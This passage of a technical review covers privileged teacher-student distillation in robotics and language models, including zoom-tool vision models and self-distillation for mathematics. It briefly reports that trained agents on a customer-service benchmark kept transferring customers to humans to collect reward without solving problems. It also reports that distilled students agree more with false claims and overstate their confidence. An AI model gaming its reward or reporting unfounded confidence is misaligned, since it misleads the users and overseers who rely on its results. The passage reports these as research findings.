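| RAIL | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 98% | 2,628 / 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning on the student's inputs | – / 100% | – / 100% | – / 78% | – / 1,824 |

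When the researchers gave students the missing information, the imitation methods came close to their teachers on all four tasks, so missing information caused most of the gap.

The success rate of RAIL's teacher fell by at most one percentage point. The adaptive teacher's fell by five to seven points, and it lost more than half its reward in the running task. Success rates do not show lost speed, however. On the 9 × 9 grid used for the corner search, a teacher that receives the target's location reaches it in 4 moves. The best search without the location visits the corners in turn and takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 moves, an average of 16, yet both have a 100% success rate.

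In the running task, RAIL's teacher even outscored the unrestricted one. The restriction could still reduce performance, though, because Mammadov and colleagues had lowered the unrestricted teacher's learning rate to stop its training from collapsing, which may have affected its score. They also lowered the learning rate for direct reinforcement learning, so the comparison with it is uncertain too.

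RAIL's teacher also has to learn to search by trial and error, like any teacher that isn't given the answer, and the simulator has to produce the student's images throughout training. Even so, training on the running task took about four hours, compared with seven for direct reinforcement learning from images. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) reported the same success rates for an earlier version on the obstacle grid and the box task. All the tests were in simulation, and there is no proof that the encoders remove everything the student cannot recover.

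*Coaching a Teachable Student* (Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar, 2023) instead trained a driving student to convert its camera features into the layout of the teacher's overhead map, so that it could copy the teacher's internal features as well as its outputs. The student scored over 20% higher than earlier students in CARLA. The conversion makes images easier to interpret, but it cannot help the student detect a pedestrian the camera does not show.

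### Training teacher and student together in small steps

In Guided Policy Optimization (GPO), Li and colleagues never let the teacher get far ahead of the student. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher acts and collects experience.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher slightly.
3. The student learns to copy the improved teacher.
4. The researchers reset the teacher to the student's policy.

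The two-door problem, where the reward for choosing the correct door is 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, shows why this helps. A student that copies a fully trained teacher keeps picking at random. In GPO, both policies start by choosing each door half the time. Suppose a small update raises the teacher's probability of choosing left to 60% when left is correct and lowers it to 45% when right is correct, with the first change larger because the reward is larger. The student copies the average, about 52%, and the teacher's probability is reset to that value in both cases. Over repeated rounds, the student learns to always choose left, which is its best policy.

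Policy averaging still occurs, but now over small updates whose size depends on the reward. In Tiger Door, once the student can use what the button reveals, pressing it is worth 9 wherever the treasure is. Opening a given door is worth 10 or −10 depending on the treasure's location, which averages to 0, so the averaged updates favour the button. Li and colleagues report that GPO found the best policy in their versions of both problems.

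They also prove that, with exact updates, the student improves as it would under direct reinforcement learning. Their practical versions replace the full reset with a limit on how far the teacher can move from the student, and train the student partly on reward.

In simulated robot control with joint speeds removed and noise added, these versions generally did better than direct reinforcement learning. Students of separately trained teachers did well on only two of the tasks, and their performance fell quickly as the noise increased. GPO also did better on most of 15 memory tasks. On one of the hardest, both versions did worse than reinforcement learning. Loosening the limit lowered performance further because the teacher came to depend on information the student's memory had lost.

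Training both policies takes about the same resources as training an ordinary teacher alone. However, the method cannot use a fixed teacher such as PDM-Lite, because it has to change the teacher in every round.

### Using reward where imitation fails

With a fixed teacher, engineers can change how the student learns. ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, gives each training state the loss

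w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss).

The weight w depends on how well an auxiliary policy, trained by imitation alone, copies the teacher in a given state. It is w = exp(−αd), where d is the KL divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary policy, and α controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. If the teacher always takes one action in a state, and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability p, then w = p^α.

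Where the auxiliary policy copies the teacher perfectly, w is 1 and the student learns only by imitation. At the start of Poisoned Doors, p is 1/3, so with α = 4, w is about 0.01 and the student learns almost entirely from reward.

In the parked van example, the auxiliary policy brakes with probability 0.1, so w is 0.66 when there is no child and 0.0001 when there is one. The imitation loss therefore keeps the examples of driving on but gives almost no weight to the examples of braking, so the student has to learn caution from the reward. Weihs and colleagues mention an alternative that measures the divergence over all states that share an observation, which would give every van image the same weight.

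ADVISOR scored 1 in Poisoned Doors, the best possible result without the teacher's private information. A student is unlikely to find the ten-symbol code from reward alone, so ADVISOR's student probably learned the code from the teacher's labels after learning from reward to choose door 1.

The results were less clear in realistic simulated homes. ADVISOR reached a given point in 88% of runs, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find a named object, it learned faster but finished at 30%, slightly below reinforcement learning at 32%. Li and colleagues found that ADVISOR behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning on a walking task where the student could rarely copy the teacher, so the effort of training the teacher was wasted.

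A poorly chosen mixture of imitation and reward can be worse than having no teacher. In the obstacle grid, Mammadov and colleagues tested COSIL, which adds an imitation term to the student's reinforcement learning objective. The student trained with COSIL never succeeded, although one trained with reinforcement learning alone always did.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Another option is to keep training the student on reward after distillation. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) did this with a humanoid robot that opens doors using a colour camera. In simulation, the teacher succeeded in 80% to 90% of attempts, and the DAgger student levelled off at 50% to 70%. Reinforcement learning then raised the student to between 81% and 86% on three types of door. The reward was mainly for getting through the door,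 with small penalties for abrupt movement.

The student learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had never demonstrated. On real doors, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators controlling the same robot.

Xue and colleagues attribute the earlier plateau to information the student could not recover. But the student later nearly matched its teacher without any new sensor, so either it could get the information by looking for it, or imitation had not taught it to use what it already saw. Continuing DAgger for an equal amount of compute would help separate these explanations, but the paper does not make this comparison.

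Distillation alone is sometimes enough. In *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team trained a humanoid to carry objects between two tables, using a mixture of behaviour cloning and DAgger with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials. The main drawback was the computing power needed to train the student, which took up to 64 graphics processors.

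Fine-tuning can fail because reinforcement learning only strengthens actions the student tries. If an imperfect imitator in Poisoned Doors still chose door 1 once in 100 rounds and entered a random code, it would get the code right about once in 5.9 million rounds. Training lasted only about 300,000 steps.

The door-opening robot's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the same weakness. It scores each attempt in a group by

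(R − mean)/standard deviation,

where R is the attempt's reward and the other two quantities come from the whole group. With a success rate of one in 1,000, a group of 64 attempts would contain no success 94% of the time. Only the penalties for abrupt movement would then differ, so the update would favour smoother failures. Xue and colleagues accordingly say that the method needs a student whose success rate is already above zero.

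Fine-tuning can also go wrong when the student has no matching critic, a value function that helps score actions. Mammadov and colleagues cite evidence that starting reinforcement learning without one can be ineffective or even make the policy worse. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing attempts with one another instead of using a critic.

### Giving private information only to the critic

In asymmetric actor-critic learning, introduced in 2017, the critic receives the simulator's exact state, while the policy, or actor, receives only the robot's observations. Engineers discard the critic after training. The actor has no teacher to copy, so policy averaging does not occur. Hu and colleagues divided the information the same way to train robots to look for objects.

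Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) explain part of the benefit in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They use the term "aliasing" for cases where a robot's limited memory is identical after different histories, even though those histories imply different states of the world.

Suppose a robot that remembers only its current image starts in room A or room B, equally often, and then reaches a doorway that looks the same from both. Runs from A end with a reward of 1 and runs from B with 0. A critic that receives only the robot's memory gives the doorway a value of ½. If it estimates each room's value from the value of the next moment, it gives both rooms ½ as well. A critic that receives the exact state gives the doorway a value of 1 when the robot came from A and 0 when it came from B, so it gives the rooms those same values.

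Lambrechts and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error after a finite amount of training. The bound for an ordinary critic includes terms caused by aliasing, which disappear when the critic also receives the state. The proof applies to linear critics, not deep networks. The best policy for the robot's observations is the same with either critic, so the result concerns how well and how fast the robot learns.

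The critic needs the robot's memory as well as the state. In Tiger Door, the treasure is in the same place before and after the robot presses the button. A critic that receives only the treasure's location gives both moments the same value, so the robot gets no credit for learning where the treasure is.

The main drawback of a privileged critic is that the actor still has to learn from images by trial and error. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding a privileged critic to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm helped more with robot control than with memory tasks.

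### Keeping the teacher and estimating its inputs

*Estimate, Don't Imitate* (Shcherba, Abel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the teacher as the deployed robot's controller and trains only a network that estimates the teacher's missing inputs, such as an object's position and velocity, from camera images. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot used a similar idea, but its network estimated a latent vector rather than physical quantities.

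The estimator has two losses. The state loss is the squared error in the estimated quantities. The action loss is the squared difference between the teacher's action on the estimate and its action on the true state. If e is the estimation error and J describes how the teacher's action changes with each estimated input, the action loss is approximately

E[eᵀJᵀJe].

An estimation error that does not change the action adds almost nothing to the action loss. Training starts with the state loss and shifts gradually to the action loss, because the action loss is useful only once the state estimates are roughly right.

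On five simulated tasks, this method succeeded between 64% and 99% of the time, while students that cloned the teacher from images never exceeded 50%. The gap was largest for pushing a cube across a table, where the method reached 99% and the best student cloned from images reached 6%. For turning a cube in the hand, the figures were 77% and less than 1%. Even a student that cloned the teacher from the exact state reached only 0.4% on that task, so missing information was not the main problem; the recordings did not teach the student how to correct its errors.

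The gradual shift helped most on a task where a robot arm moves two balls to target positions on an open tray. The arm succeeded 64% of the time with the gradual shift, 29% with the state loss alone, and under 1% with either an abrupt switch or the action loss alone.

All the competing students trained on fixed recordings, and none used DAgger, so these results do not show that estimation is better than a full distillation procedure. Some of the students were also undertrained. On another tray task, tripling the training raised the score of the student given the exact state from 24% to 83%.

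The system succeeded in 19 of 25 trials (76%) on a real arm that pushes a cube to a target position and angle, compared with 99% in simulation. A safety system stopped two further attempts, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 70%. Shcherba and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the simulator not accurately reproducing how the real cube moves.

### Why a best guess can be unsafe

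The estimator gives the teacher a single state with no measure of its certainty. The teacher then takes the right action for that state, which may be a poor choice given the other possible states. Suppose there is a child behind one in ten parked vans, and the penalty is 1 for braking and 1,000 for hitting a child. Driving on has an average penalty of 100, so the car should brake at every van. But the most likely state is "no child", so a teacher given only that estimate drives on.

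An averaged estimate can be as misleading as an averaged steering command, because it can put an obstacle in the middle of the lane when the obstacle is always on the left or the right. The action loss doesn't solve this, because for an ambiguous image it is smallest when the action the teacher takes given the estimate is as close as possible to the average of the correct actions, which is policy averaging again.

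Li and colleagues point out that reconstructing the state works only in decodable tasks, where the robot's history determines the state. Shcherba and colleagues leave estimators that account for uncertainty to future work. Giving the teacher a probability distribution over states would not be enough by itself, because a teacher trained only on exact states has never learned to act on distributions.

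### Matching repairs to failures

These methods mostly address information the student lacks, and none is designed to remove an inherited shortcut. RAIL's encoders can keep any cue that both teacher and student observe, and methods that keep the teacher at deployment also keep its shortcuts. Reward learning does not discourage a shortcut that still earns reward in the simulator. Most of the evidence that shortcuts can be repaired comes from changing the student's inputs, network or training data.

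| Failure | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher acts on facts the student lacks | Restrict the teacher | Mammadov and colleagues: students within one point of their teachers on three simulated tasks. Nguyen and colleagues: higher driving scores, possibly helped by other changes |
| Teacher acts on facts the student lacks | Train teacher and student together | Li and colleagues: generally better than separately trained teachers in simulated robot control |
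| Teacher's choices differ too much between similar states | Train the teacher with more motor noise | Song and colleagues: large improvement for a simulated humanoid, modest for a dog |
| Teacher never looks or searches | Reinforcement learning after distillation | Xue and colleagues: from 50–70% to 81–86% on simulated doors |
| Teacher never looks or searches | Private information for scoring actions only | Hu and colleagues: 89% on a real arm, compared with 55% without it |
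| Teacher never looks or searches | Learning from the student's failed attempts | Poddar and colleagues: 92% when picking up a cube by touch in simulation, compared with 48% for behaviour cloning |
| Student reaches situations the teacher never visited | DAgger | Boyalakuntla and colleagues: from 67% to 88% in simulation with the same number of labels |
| Student has the information but copies the teacher badly | Keep the teacher and estimate its inputs | Shcherba and colleagues: 77% when turning a cube in simulation, compared with under 1% for cloning; no comparison with DAgger |
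| Student finds its own shortcut | Change how the cue enters the network, or vary the training data | Nguyen and colleagues: driving score from 34 to 41. Jaeger and colleagues: far fewer collisions with fixed objects |
| Student inherits the teacher's shortcut | Withhold the cue from the student | *VE2VF*: a student without a camera could not copy its teacher's reliance on visual details; indirect evidence only |

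## Does the same failure appear in language models?

The same failure appears at least in models that answer questions about images. After training with a teacher that receives an enlarged view, these models copy its confidence and use their own zoom tool less often. For text, privileged training improves some models and harms others, and researchers disagree about how much the privileged information itself contributes.

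### How a model can teach itself

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so choosing a token corresponds to a robot choosing an action. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the motivation for this method to DAgger.

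In the privileged version, the teacher is often a copy of the student with something extra in its input, such as a worked solution, a hint, an error message or an enlarged part of an image. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the standard procedure for mathematics, called on-policy self-distillation:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
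2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student, receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, averaged over all positions.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss. If the student gives the word "wait" a probability of 10% at some position and the teacher gives it 2%, the student becomes less likely to write "wait" there.

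*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) lists three reasons why self-distillation is popular. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score per attempt, engineers don't need a larger model as the teacher, and the student trains on situations it reaches itself. The student writes far fewer tokens than in reinforcement learning, but each training step can take longer. Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which a step took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 seconds with reinforcement learning.

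The deployed student has to answer without the extra input, so its loss splits into a fitting error and a residual, as it does for a robot.

### A teacher with an enlarged view

The closest test of the robotics findings is LEAP (Learning to Equalize Access to the Privileged View). *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about small details in large pictures, such as the letters on a distant sign. The student receives the whole picture, while the teacher receives an enlarged crop of the part that contains the evidence.

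Every pixel in the teacher's crop is also in the student's whole picture. But the model converts each picture into a limited number of visual tokens, and the evidence fills a median of 68% of the teacher's tokens and 1.1% of the student's. The untrained model answers 50.6% of forced-choice questions correctly when given the whole picture and 77.2% when given the crop.

Dai and colleagues examined Vision-OPD, VAD, OPD-Aha and OPD-V, four publicly released students that other groups had trained with such teachers. All four start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model that can call a zoom tool.

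| Model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Says "yes" to a false claim | Questions on which it zooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before distillation | 70.53% | 35.1% | 100% |
| Vision-OPD | 76.75% | 52.5% | 49.7% |
| VAD | 79.13% | 61.0% | 58.7% |
| OPD-Aha | 80.54% | 49.2% | 22.8% |
| OPD-V | 77.35% | 62.8% | 7.1% |
| LEAP | 82.24% | 45.3% | 87.3% |

All four released students clearly outperform the original model on the benchmarks. In separate tests, shown in the other two columns, they agree with false claims 14 to 28 points more often and zoom much less.

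The false-claim test uses 815 question-picture pairs, with each question worded once as a true claim and once as a false one. The students also said "yes" to true claims 14 to 24 percentage points more often, so they became no better at telling true claims from false ones. When Dai and colleagues masked the evidence, the original model declined to answer 74% of the time, and the students declined 25 to 46 percentage points less often.

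Policy averaging explains part of this. If the student cannot make out the detail that separates a true claim from a false one, it has to give both the same probability of "yes". The teacher can see the detail in its crop, so it rarely declines to answer. The student learns from the teacher to answer rather than decline, even when it cannot see the detail that justified the teacher's answers, which is unsupported behaviour.

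But averaging doesn't explain why the answers shifted towards "yes" and not "no". In another test, the researchers asked whether certain objects were in a picture without supplying one. The released students said "yes" 32% to 93% of the time, compared with at most 3% for the original models. This looks more like a shortcut the students developed themselves. It could come from training questions that are mostly about things that are present, though the experiments don't test this.

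The loss of zooming is easier to explain. The teacher already has the crop and never zooms, so the student cannot learn to zoom from its labels, as Walsman and colleagues' work on "impossibly good" teachers predicts. The students still had the skill. When the researchers forced them to zoom, their first crop contained the centre of the evidence about 75% of the time, the same as for the original model. But when the students could choose whether to zoom, they scored 2 to 7 points lower with the tool than without it, while the original model scored 9.5 points higher with it.

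Dai and colleagues reproduced both effects with students they trained themselves. A student of the plain crop teacher agreed with false claims 8.6 points more often than the original model and zoomed on 48.3% of questions. A second student learned from a sharpened target,

T ∝ p₊ (p₊/p₀)^β,

where p₊ is the teacher's probability for a token given the crop and p₀ is its probability given a blank image. This gives extra weight to tokens that the crop makes more likely. If there are two possible tokens, and the crop raises the probability of one from 50% to 60%, the target with β = 4 gives that token 88%. The sharpened target improved accuracy but made both side effects worse. False agreement rose by 12.5 points over the original model, and zooming fell to 13.0% of questions.

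The second student may instead have stopped zooming because it practised answering directly, since its training never offered it the zoom tool. Training a student with a teacher that receives an irrelevant crop would help separate the effect of this practice from the effect of the better view, but none of the ablations does this.

### Teaching the student when and where to zoom

Robot students learned to look when engineers added a reward to the teacher's labels, and LEAP works the same way. The first token the student writes either opens a zoom request or begins the answer. Three training signals then cover three separate decisions:

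- *What to answer.* The student learns from the sharpened target.
- *Where to look.* The student proposes regions to enlarge, and its reward is the area that its best region shares with the teacher's crop, divided by the area the two cover together. A region that contains the whole crop but is twice as large earns 0.5.
- *When to look.* The student answers each question several times without zooming. Training then makes it more inclined to zoom on the questions it failed most often.

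The second and third signals need no new annotation because the teacher's crop already marks the right region and the training data contain the correct answers.

The four-billion-parameter version scored 5.49 points higher than Vision-OPD on the six benchmarks, and a nine-billion-parameter version scored 3.49 points higher. They beat OPD-Aha, the best of the earlier students, by only 1.70 and 0.78 points, respectively. On ZoomBench, a test of small details, the smaller student scored 69.59% with regions it chose itself and 69.47% when the researchers supplied the correct ones.

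Zooming returned on most questions only when the student had learned from both new signals, where to look and when to look. The student zoomed on 87.3% of questions with both signals, 33.2% with only where to look, and 1.9% with only when to look.

Dai and colleagues also tried rewarding the region choice only when the final answer was correct. In that version, 54% of the correct answers that followed a zoom were given after the crop had missed the evidence, compared with 18% with the overlap reward. The whole picture stays in the student's input, so the student can zoom in on the wrong place, answer correctly and still be rewarded.

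The repair works better for zooming than for caution. LEAP's student still agrees with false claims 10.2 points more often than the original model. When the evidence is masked, it declines to answer 35.5 points less often than the original, a larger drop than Vision-OPD's 25 points. LEAP's student agrees with fewer false claims than any of the four released students, but those came from different training pipelines. Within Dai and colleagues' pipeline, the two new signals reduced the increase in false agreement only from 12.5 to 10.2 points, and the student of the plain crop teacher had a smaller increase, 8.6 points.

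### Learning from another model's actions

Some of the best results for privileged training of language models come from agents that use tools over many steps. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models and show only the actions, so a student cannot copy the reasoning. π-Distill, the method introduced in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026), instead gives those actions to the teacher as privileged information.

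One network plays both roles. As the teacher it receives a record of the stronger model's successful actions, and as the student it does not. The teacher's objective is

E[R] − β KL(π_T‖π_S),

where R is the reward for completing the task. The second term is the same kind of penalty that Messikommer and colleagues used for drones and robot arms. The student learns from the teacher's attempts, weighted by their reward, and both roles can train at the same time.

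Penaloza and colleagues collected successful runs from DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, whose visible reasoning let them compare π-Distill with methods that also copy the reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B and two other models on TravelPlanner (45 training and 180 test tasks) and the retail part of τ-Bench, which simulates customer service (500 training and 115 test tasks). The usual industry method is to fine-tune on full reasoning traces and then apply reinforcement learning. π-Distill did better than this on both benchmarks, although it used only the actions. A second method, in which the student acts and the privileged teacher scores it, did better than the industry method only in some cases.

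Two features of the setting probably help. The student can recover much of the information the teacher receives, for example by using a customer's email address to look up their account number. Both roles also learn from reward, so the student doesn't rely on imitation alone. Early experiments that trained the teacher first and then distilled it gave worse results, consistent with the Guided Policy Optimization results on simulated robots.

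Training with reward also produced a shortcut. Models kept transferring the customer to a human agent to earn reward without solving the problem, so the researchers had to remove the transfer tool.

### Appealing to a solution the student never received

A student language model trained on mathematics sometimes copies its teacher too literally. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trained student that mentions a "reference solution" in its answer, although only the teacher had received one. The teacher could also favour a final result before the student had written the steps leading to it.

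To measure the mismatch, Zhang had a student answer 1,000 mathematics problems and scored the same answers with and without the solution in the input. One measure was how much probability the teacher gave to tokens that were unlikely under the student. It rose towards the end of the answers and was higher when the reference solution was longer. This is probably because small departures from the reference add up, until the teacher gives high probability to the next step of a solution that the student's answer no longer follows.

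The teacher also did worse on problems with longer solutions. In a test on 5,000 problems, it solved 90.2% within four attempts when the solution was shorter than 128 tokens, but only 9.1% when the solution had 768 to 1,024 tokens. This comparison is weak because problems with long solutions are usually hard. The group with the longest solutions may also contain very few problems, since one success in eleven rounds to 9.1%.

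The proposed repair, Anchored Residual On-Policy Distillation (AR-OPD), uses two teachers. One receives the first half of the solution and the other receives all of it. The student's target is

log q = log q_part + λ(log q_full − log q_part) − C,

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0 the student copies the half-informed teacher, and with λ = 1 it copies the fully informed one. Suppose the half-informed teacher gives a 10% probability to stating the final answer now and 90% to continuing the derivation, while the fully informed teacher reverses these figures. With λ = 0.5, the target gives each choice 50%.

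Zhang tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with benchmarks in mathematics, programming, chemistry and medicine. On average, AR-OPD scored 12.1 points higher than the original model, 7.9 higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions and 2.3 higher than distillation from the fully informed teacher. That distillation still gained 9.8 points over the original model, so the mismatch removed only a small part of the benefit. AR-OPD also reduced premature or unsupported steps by 21.7%, but most of them remained.

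### Reasoning models that check their work less

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For models that were, called thinking models, the overall effect can be negative. A widely cited loss of "up to 17%" comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, in which Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Each model's teacher was a copy of that model, given the full solution as privileged information. They then gave the models 16 attempts at each of 90 competition problems.

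All five models lost accuracy. The largest relative loss was 17%, for Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy fell 6.4 percentage points, from 37.2% to 30.8%. The smallest loss was 0.8 points, for OLMo-7B-Think.

Kaur and colleagues also varied the teacher while keeping the student the same:

| Teacher of Qwen3-1.7B | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, given only the problem | 39.2% |
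| Qwen3-8B, given the problem and the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, given the problem and the solution | 30.8% |

The middle two rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the teacher had the solution. The student scored 4.2 points lower when the teacher had it. The drop was smaller when the self-teacher received only the final answer.

The drop in performance appeared only when the models were allowed long answers. With answers capped at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the distilled models did as well as the originals or better. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, they mostly did worse, and their answers were much shorter than the originals'. The teacher's answers also became shorter when it was given the solution, but it still solved the problems.

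Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the solution discourages the student from reconsidering. In one example, the student was heading for the correct answer and wrote "but" to question a step. The student gave that word more than 300,000 times the probability the teacher did. After distillation from the larger teacher with the solution, the student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per 1,000 tokens. When the teacher did not have the solution, the rate barely changed, at 3.79.

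This resembles the loss of zooming. A mathematical answer follows from the problem, so a student can often recover it by reasoning for long enough and checking its steps, just as LEAP's student can recover the crop. The teacher doesn't need to check, and its scores discourage the checking that the student needs to recover the answer. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Across the five self-distilled models, words that signal backtracking became only about 2% less frequent per 1,000 tokens, and Kaur and colleagues say that their measurements do not establish a cause.

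### Confidence without the evidence for it

A student can also copy its teacher's confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. A teacher that has been given the solution can justifiably report a confidence near 1. The student learns to report the same confidence, even on questions it usually gets wrong.

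Two methods of privileged self-distillation raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and tool use, in all eight comparisons. With the method called SDFT, Qwen3-8B's confidence in its tool use rose from 0.971 to 0.996, while its accuracy was 67.6%. Its confidence became nearly useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. After training, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 8.5% of the time, down from 39.6%, mainly because so many answers had the same score.

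Distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight of the paper's comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence. This contradicts the paper's statement that distillation widens the gap. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points. The models were badly overconfident before distillation, and most of that overconfidence remained afterward.

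The fix, called CaOPD, replaces the teacher's confidence in the training target with the student's actual success rate over several attempts at each question. If the student succeeds in three attempts out of eight, it learns to report 0.375. Training is unchanged for everything before the confidence statement.

With CaOPD, Qwen3-8B's average confidence in its tool use came within one point of its accuracy, which rose slightly to 70.6%. But overconfidence on some answers still cancelled out underconfidence on others in that average. When the researchers grouped answers by confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 23 points, down from 32. On science questions, CaOPD overcorrected, leaving the model's confidence about 12 points below its accuracy.

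### Does the privileged information matter?

Two studies from 2026 question the usual explanation for the gains. Besides having the solution, a privileged teacher has a longer prompt than its student, with a worked example, and researchers may run it in a different mode. Qwen3 models, for example, can switch between a thinking mode and a faster non-thinking mode, and a common recipe pairs a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student.

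In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) separated these differences by changing what the teacher received. They trained a non-thinking Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 10,000 science problems, then averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks for each.

| Teacher | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
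| None | 35.6% | 52.8% |
| Non-thinking, with the correct solution | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Non-thinking, with the solution to another problem | 67.6% | 53.7% |
| Thinking, with the correct solution | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Thinking, with no solution | 60.3% | 60.8% |

Giving a thinking teacher the solution made almost no difference to the average. In mathematics, a non-thinking teacher worked better with the solution to a different problem than with the correct one. The added text must have had an effect, because without it that teacher would be identical to the student at the start of training and would have nothing to teach. But the effect could not have depended on knowing the answer. One explanation that fits the imitation gap is that an unrelated solution encourages careful written reasoning without revealing anything about the answer, so the student can copy all of the resulting behaviour.

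To see what the student had learned, Shrestha and Tessier split the difference between teacher and student into two parts:

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

T is the teacher's probability for a token, S is the student's, and N is the teacher's probability without the solution. The first part, the difference between T and N, is the effect of the solution. The second part, the difference between N and S, is the effect of everything else, such as the thinking mode. With a thinking teacher, the student's changes followed the second part more closely than the first. This suggests the student was recovering a way of reasoning that the original model already had. However, the measurement does not prove this, because much of the same match appeared with the teacher's probabilities for a different problem. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, another paper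 from 2026, makes a similar claim in its subtitle, "They Were Thinking Switches All Along".

Giving the solution to a thinking teacher did help smaller models trained on mathematics. A four-billion-parameter student did better on all three competition benchmarks when its teacher had the solution. But for the smallest model on science problems, removing the solution improved the results. Each condition had only one training run.

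Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, using three sizes of Qwen3. They trained non-thinking students with thinking teachers and tested them in thinking mode. Average accuracy was 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with the solution and 55.4% after training without it. About 1.9 points of the 2.7-point gain therefore did not depend on the solution and most likely came from the thinking mode.

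In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7% when student and teacher both used thinking mode. This supports Kaur and colleagues' finding that privileged self-distillation can harm thinking models, but it fits their explanation less well, because Li's students wrote answers that were 18% longer after training, while Kaur's wrote shorter ones. The two groups used different losses and trained on answers of different lengths, so the change in length may depend on such settings. Li and colleagues also found that longer training generally made models worse, and that thinking models improved only in some of the cases where the training answers were short.

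These results weaken the claim that students improve because they absorb the privileged solution, but they have less bearing on the harms. Kaur and colleagues compared the same larger teacher with and without the solution, and their results are direct evidence that the solution can hurt a thinking student. LEAP is a different case because its crop contains evidence that the model cannot otherwise make out.

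Small benchmarks and a narrow choice of models add to the uncertainty. Robert and Qader point out that one changed answer moves the score on a 30-problem competition test by more than three points, and that Qwen models can improve even when their training signal is random. They recommend a control with irrelevant privileged information and a replication outside the Qwen family. Shrestha and Tessier ran the control but used only Qwen3. Kaur and colleagues included a model from another family, OLMo-7B-Think, and it was the one that lost only 0.8 points.

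## How far do the robotics lessons apply to distilling capable AI systems?

In most distillation of language models, engineers send prompts to a strong model and train a smaller one to reproduce its answers. Both models receive the same prompts, and the teacher isn't deliberately given extra information, so the student does not appear to be missing anything. The lessons from robotics still apply when the teacher's answer depended on something outside the prompt, such as a search result. They apply less well when the student is only less capable than the teacher, and they don't explain why some traits pass from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

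### What plays the part of privileged information?

If the teacher works from the prompt alone, there is no hidden fact to average over, so any difference between teacher and student is fitting error. But a strong model often has more than the prompt:

- *Tool results and retrieved documents* are the closest match to a simulator's hidden state. If the teacher looks up an exchange rate before answering, the same question gets a different answer each day. A student trained on the final answers, without the lookup, can only learn to produce a plausible rate.
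- *A hidden system prompt*, the operator's instructions that precede the user's message, causes averaging only if it varies. If every example comes from a teacher with the same instruction to be brief, the student can absorb the instruction completely. If half come from a teacher with an instruction to be thorough, the student learns a mixture.
- *Reasoning that the teacher does not pass on* follows from the prompt, so a capable enough student could work it out. But if the training data contain only final answers, the student has no example of the steps.
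- *Knowledge* is stored in the teacher's weights. A student can memorise the answers it trains on, but they do not help it with a new question about a different obscure fact.

### Does training on unknown facts teach a model to make facts up?

Suppose the teacher knows the birthplace of an obscure composer and the student does not. In training, the student has to name a town it has no basis for choosing. After many such examples, it may learn to guess confidently whenever a name is unfamiliar. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) describe this as a common conjecture, citing John Schulman among others, and test part of it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

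They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, with correct answers from a database. They counted a fact as unknown if the model failed to produce the answer in any of 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm until it had fitted many of them. After that, its accuracy on other questions fell almost in a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

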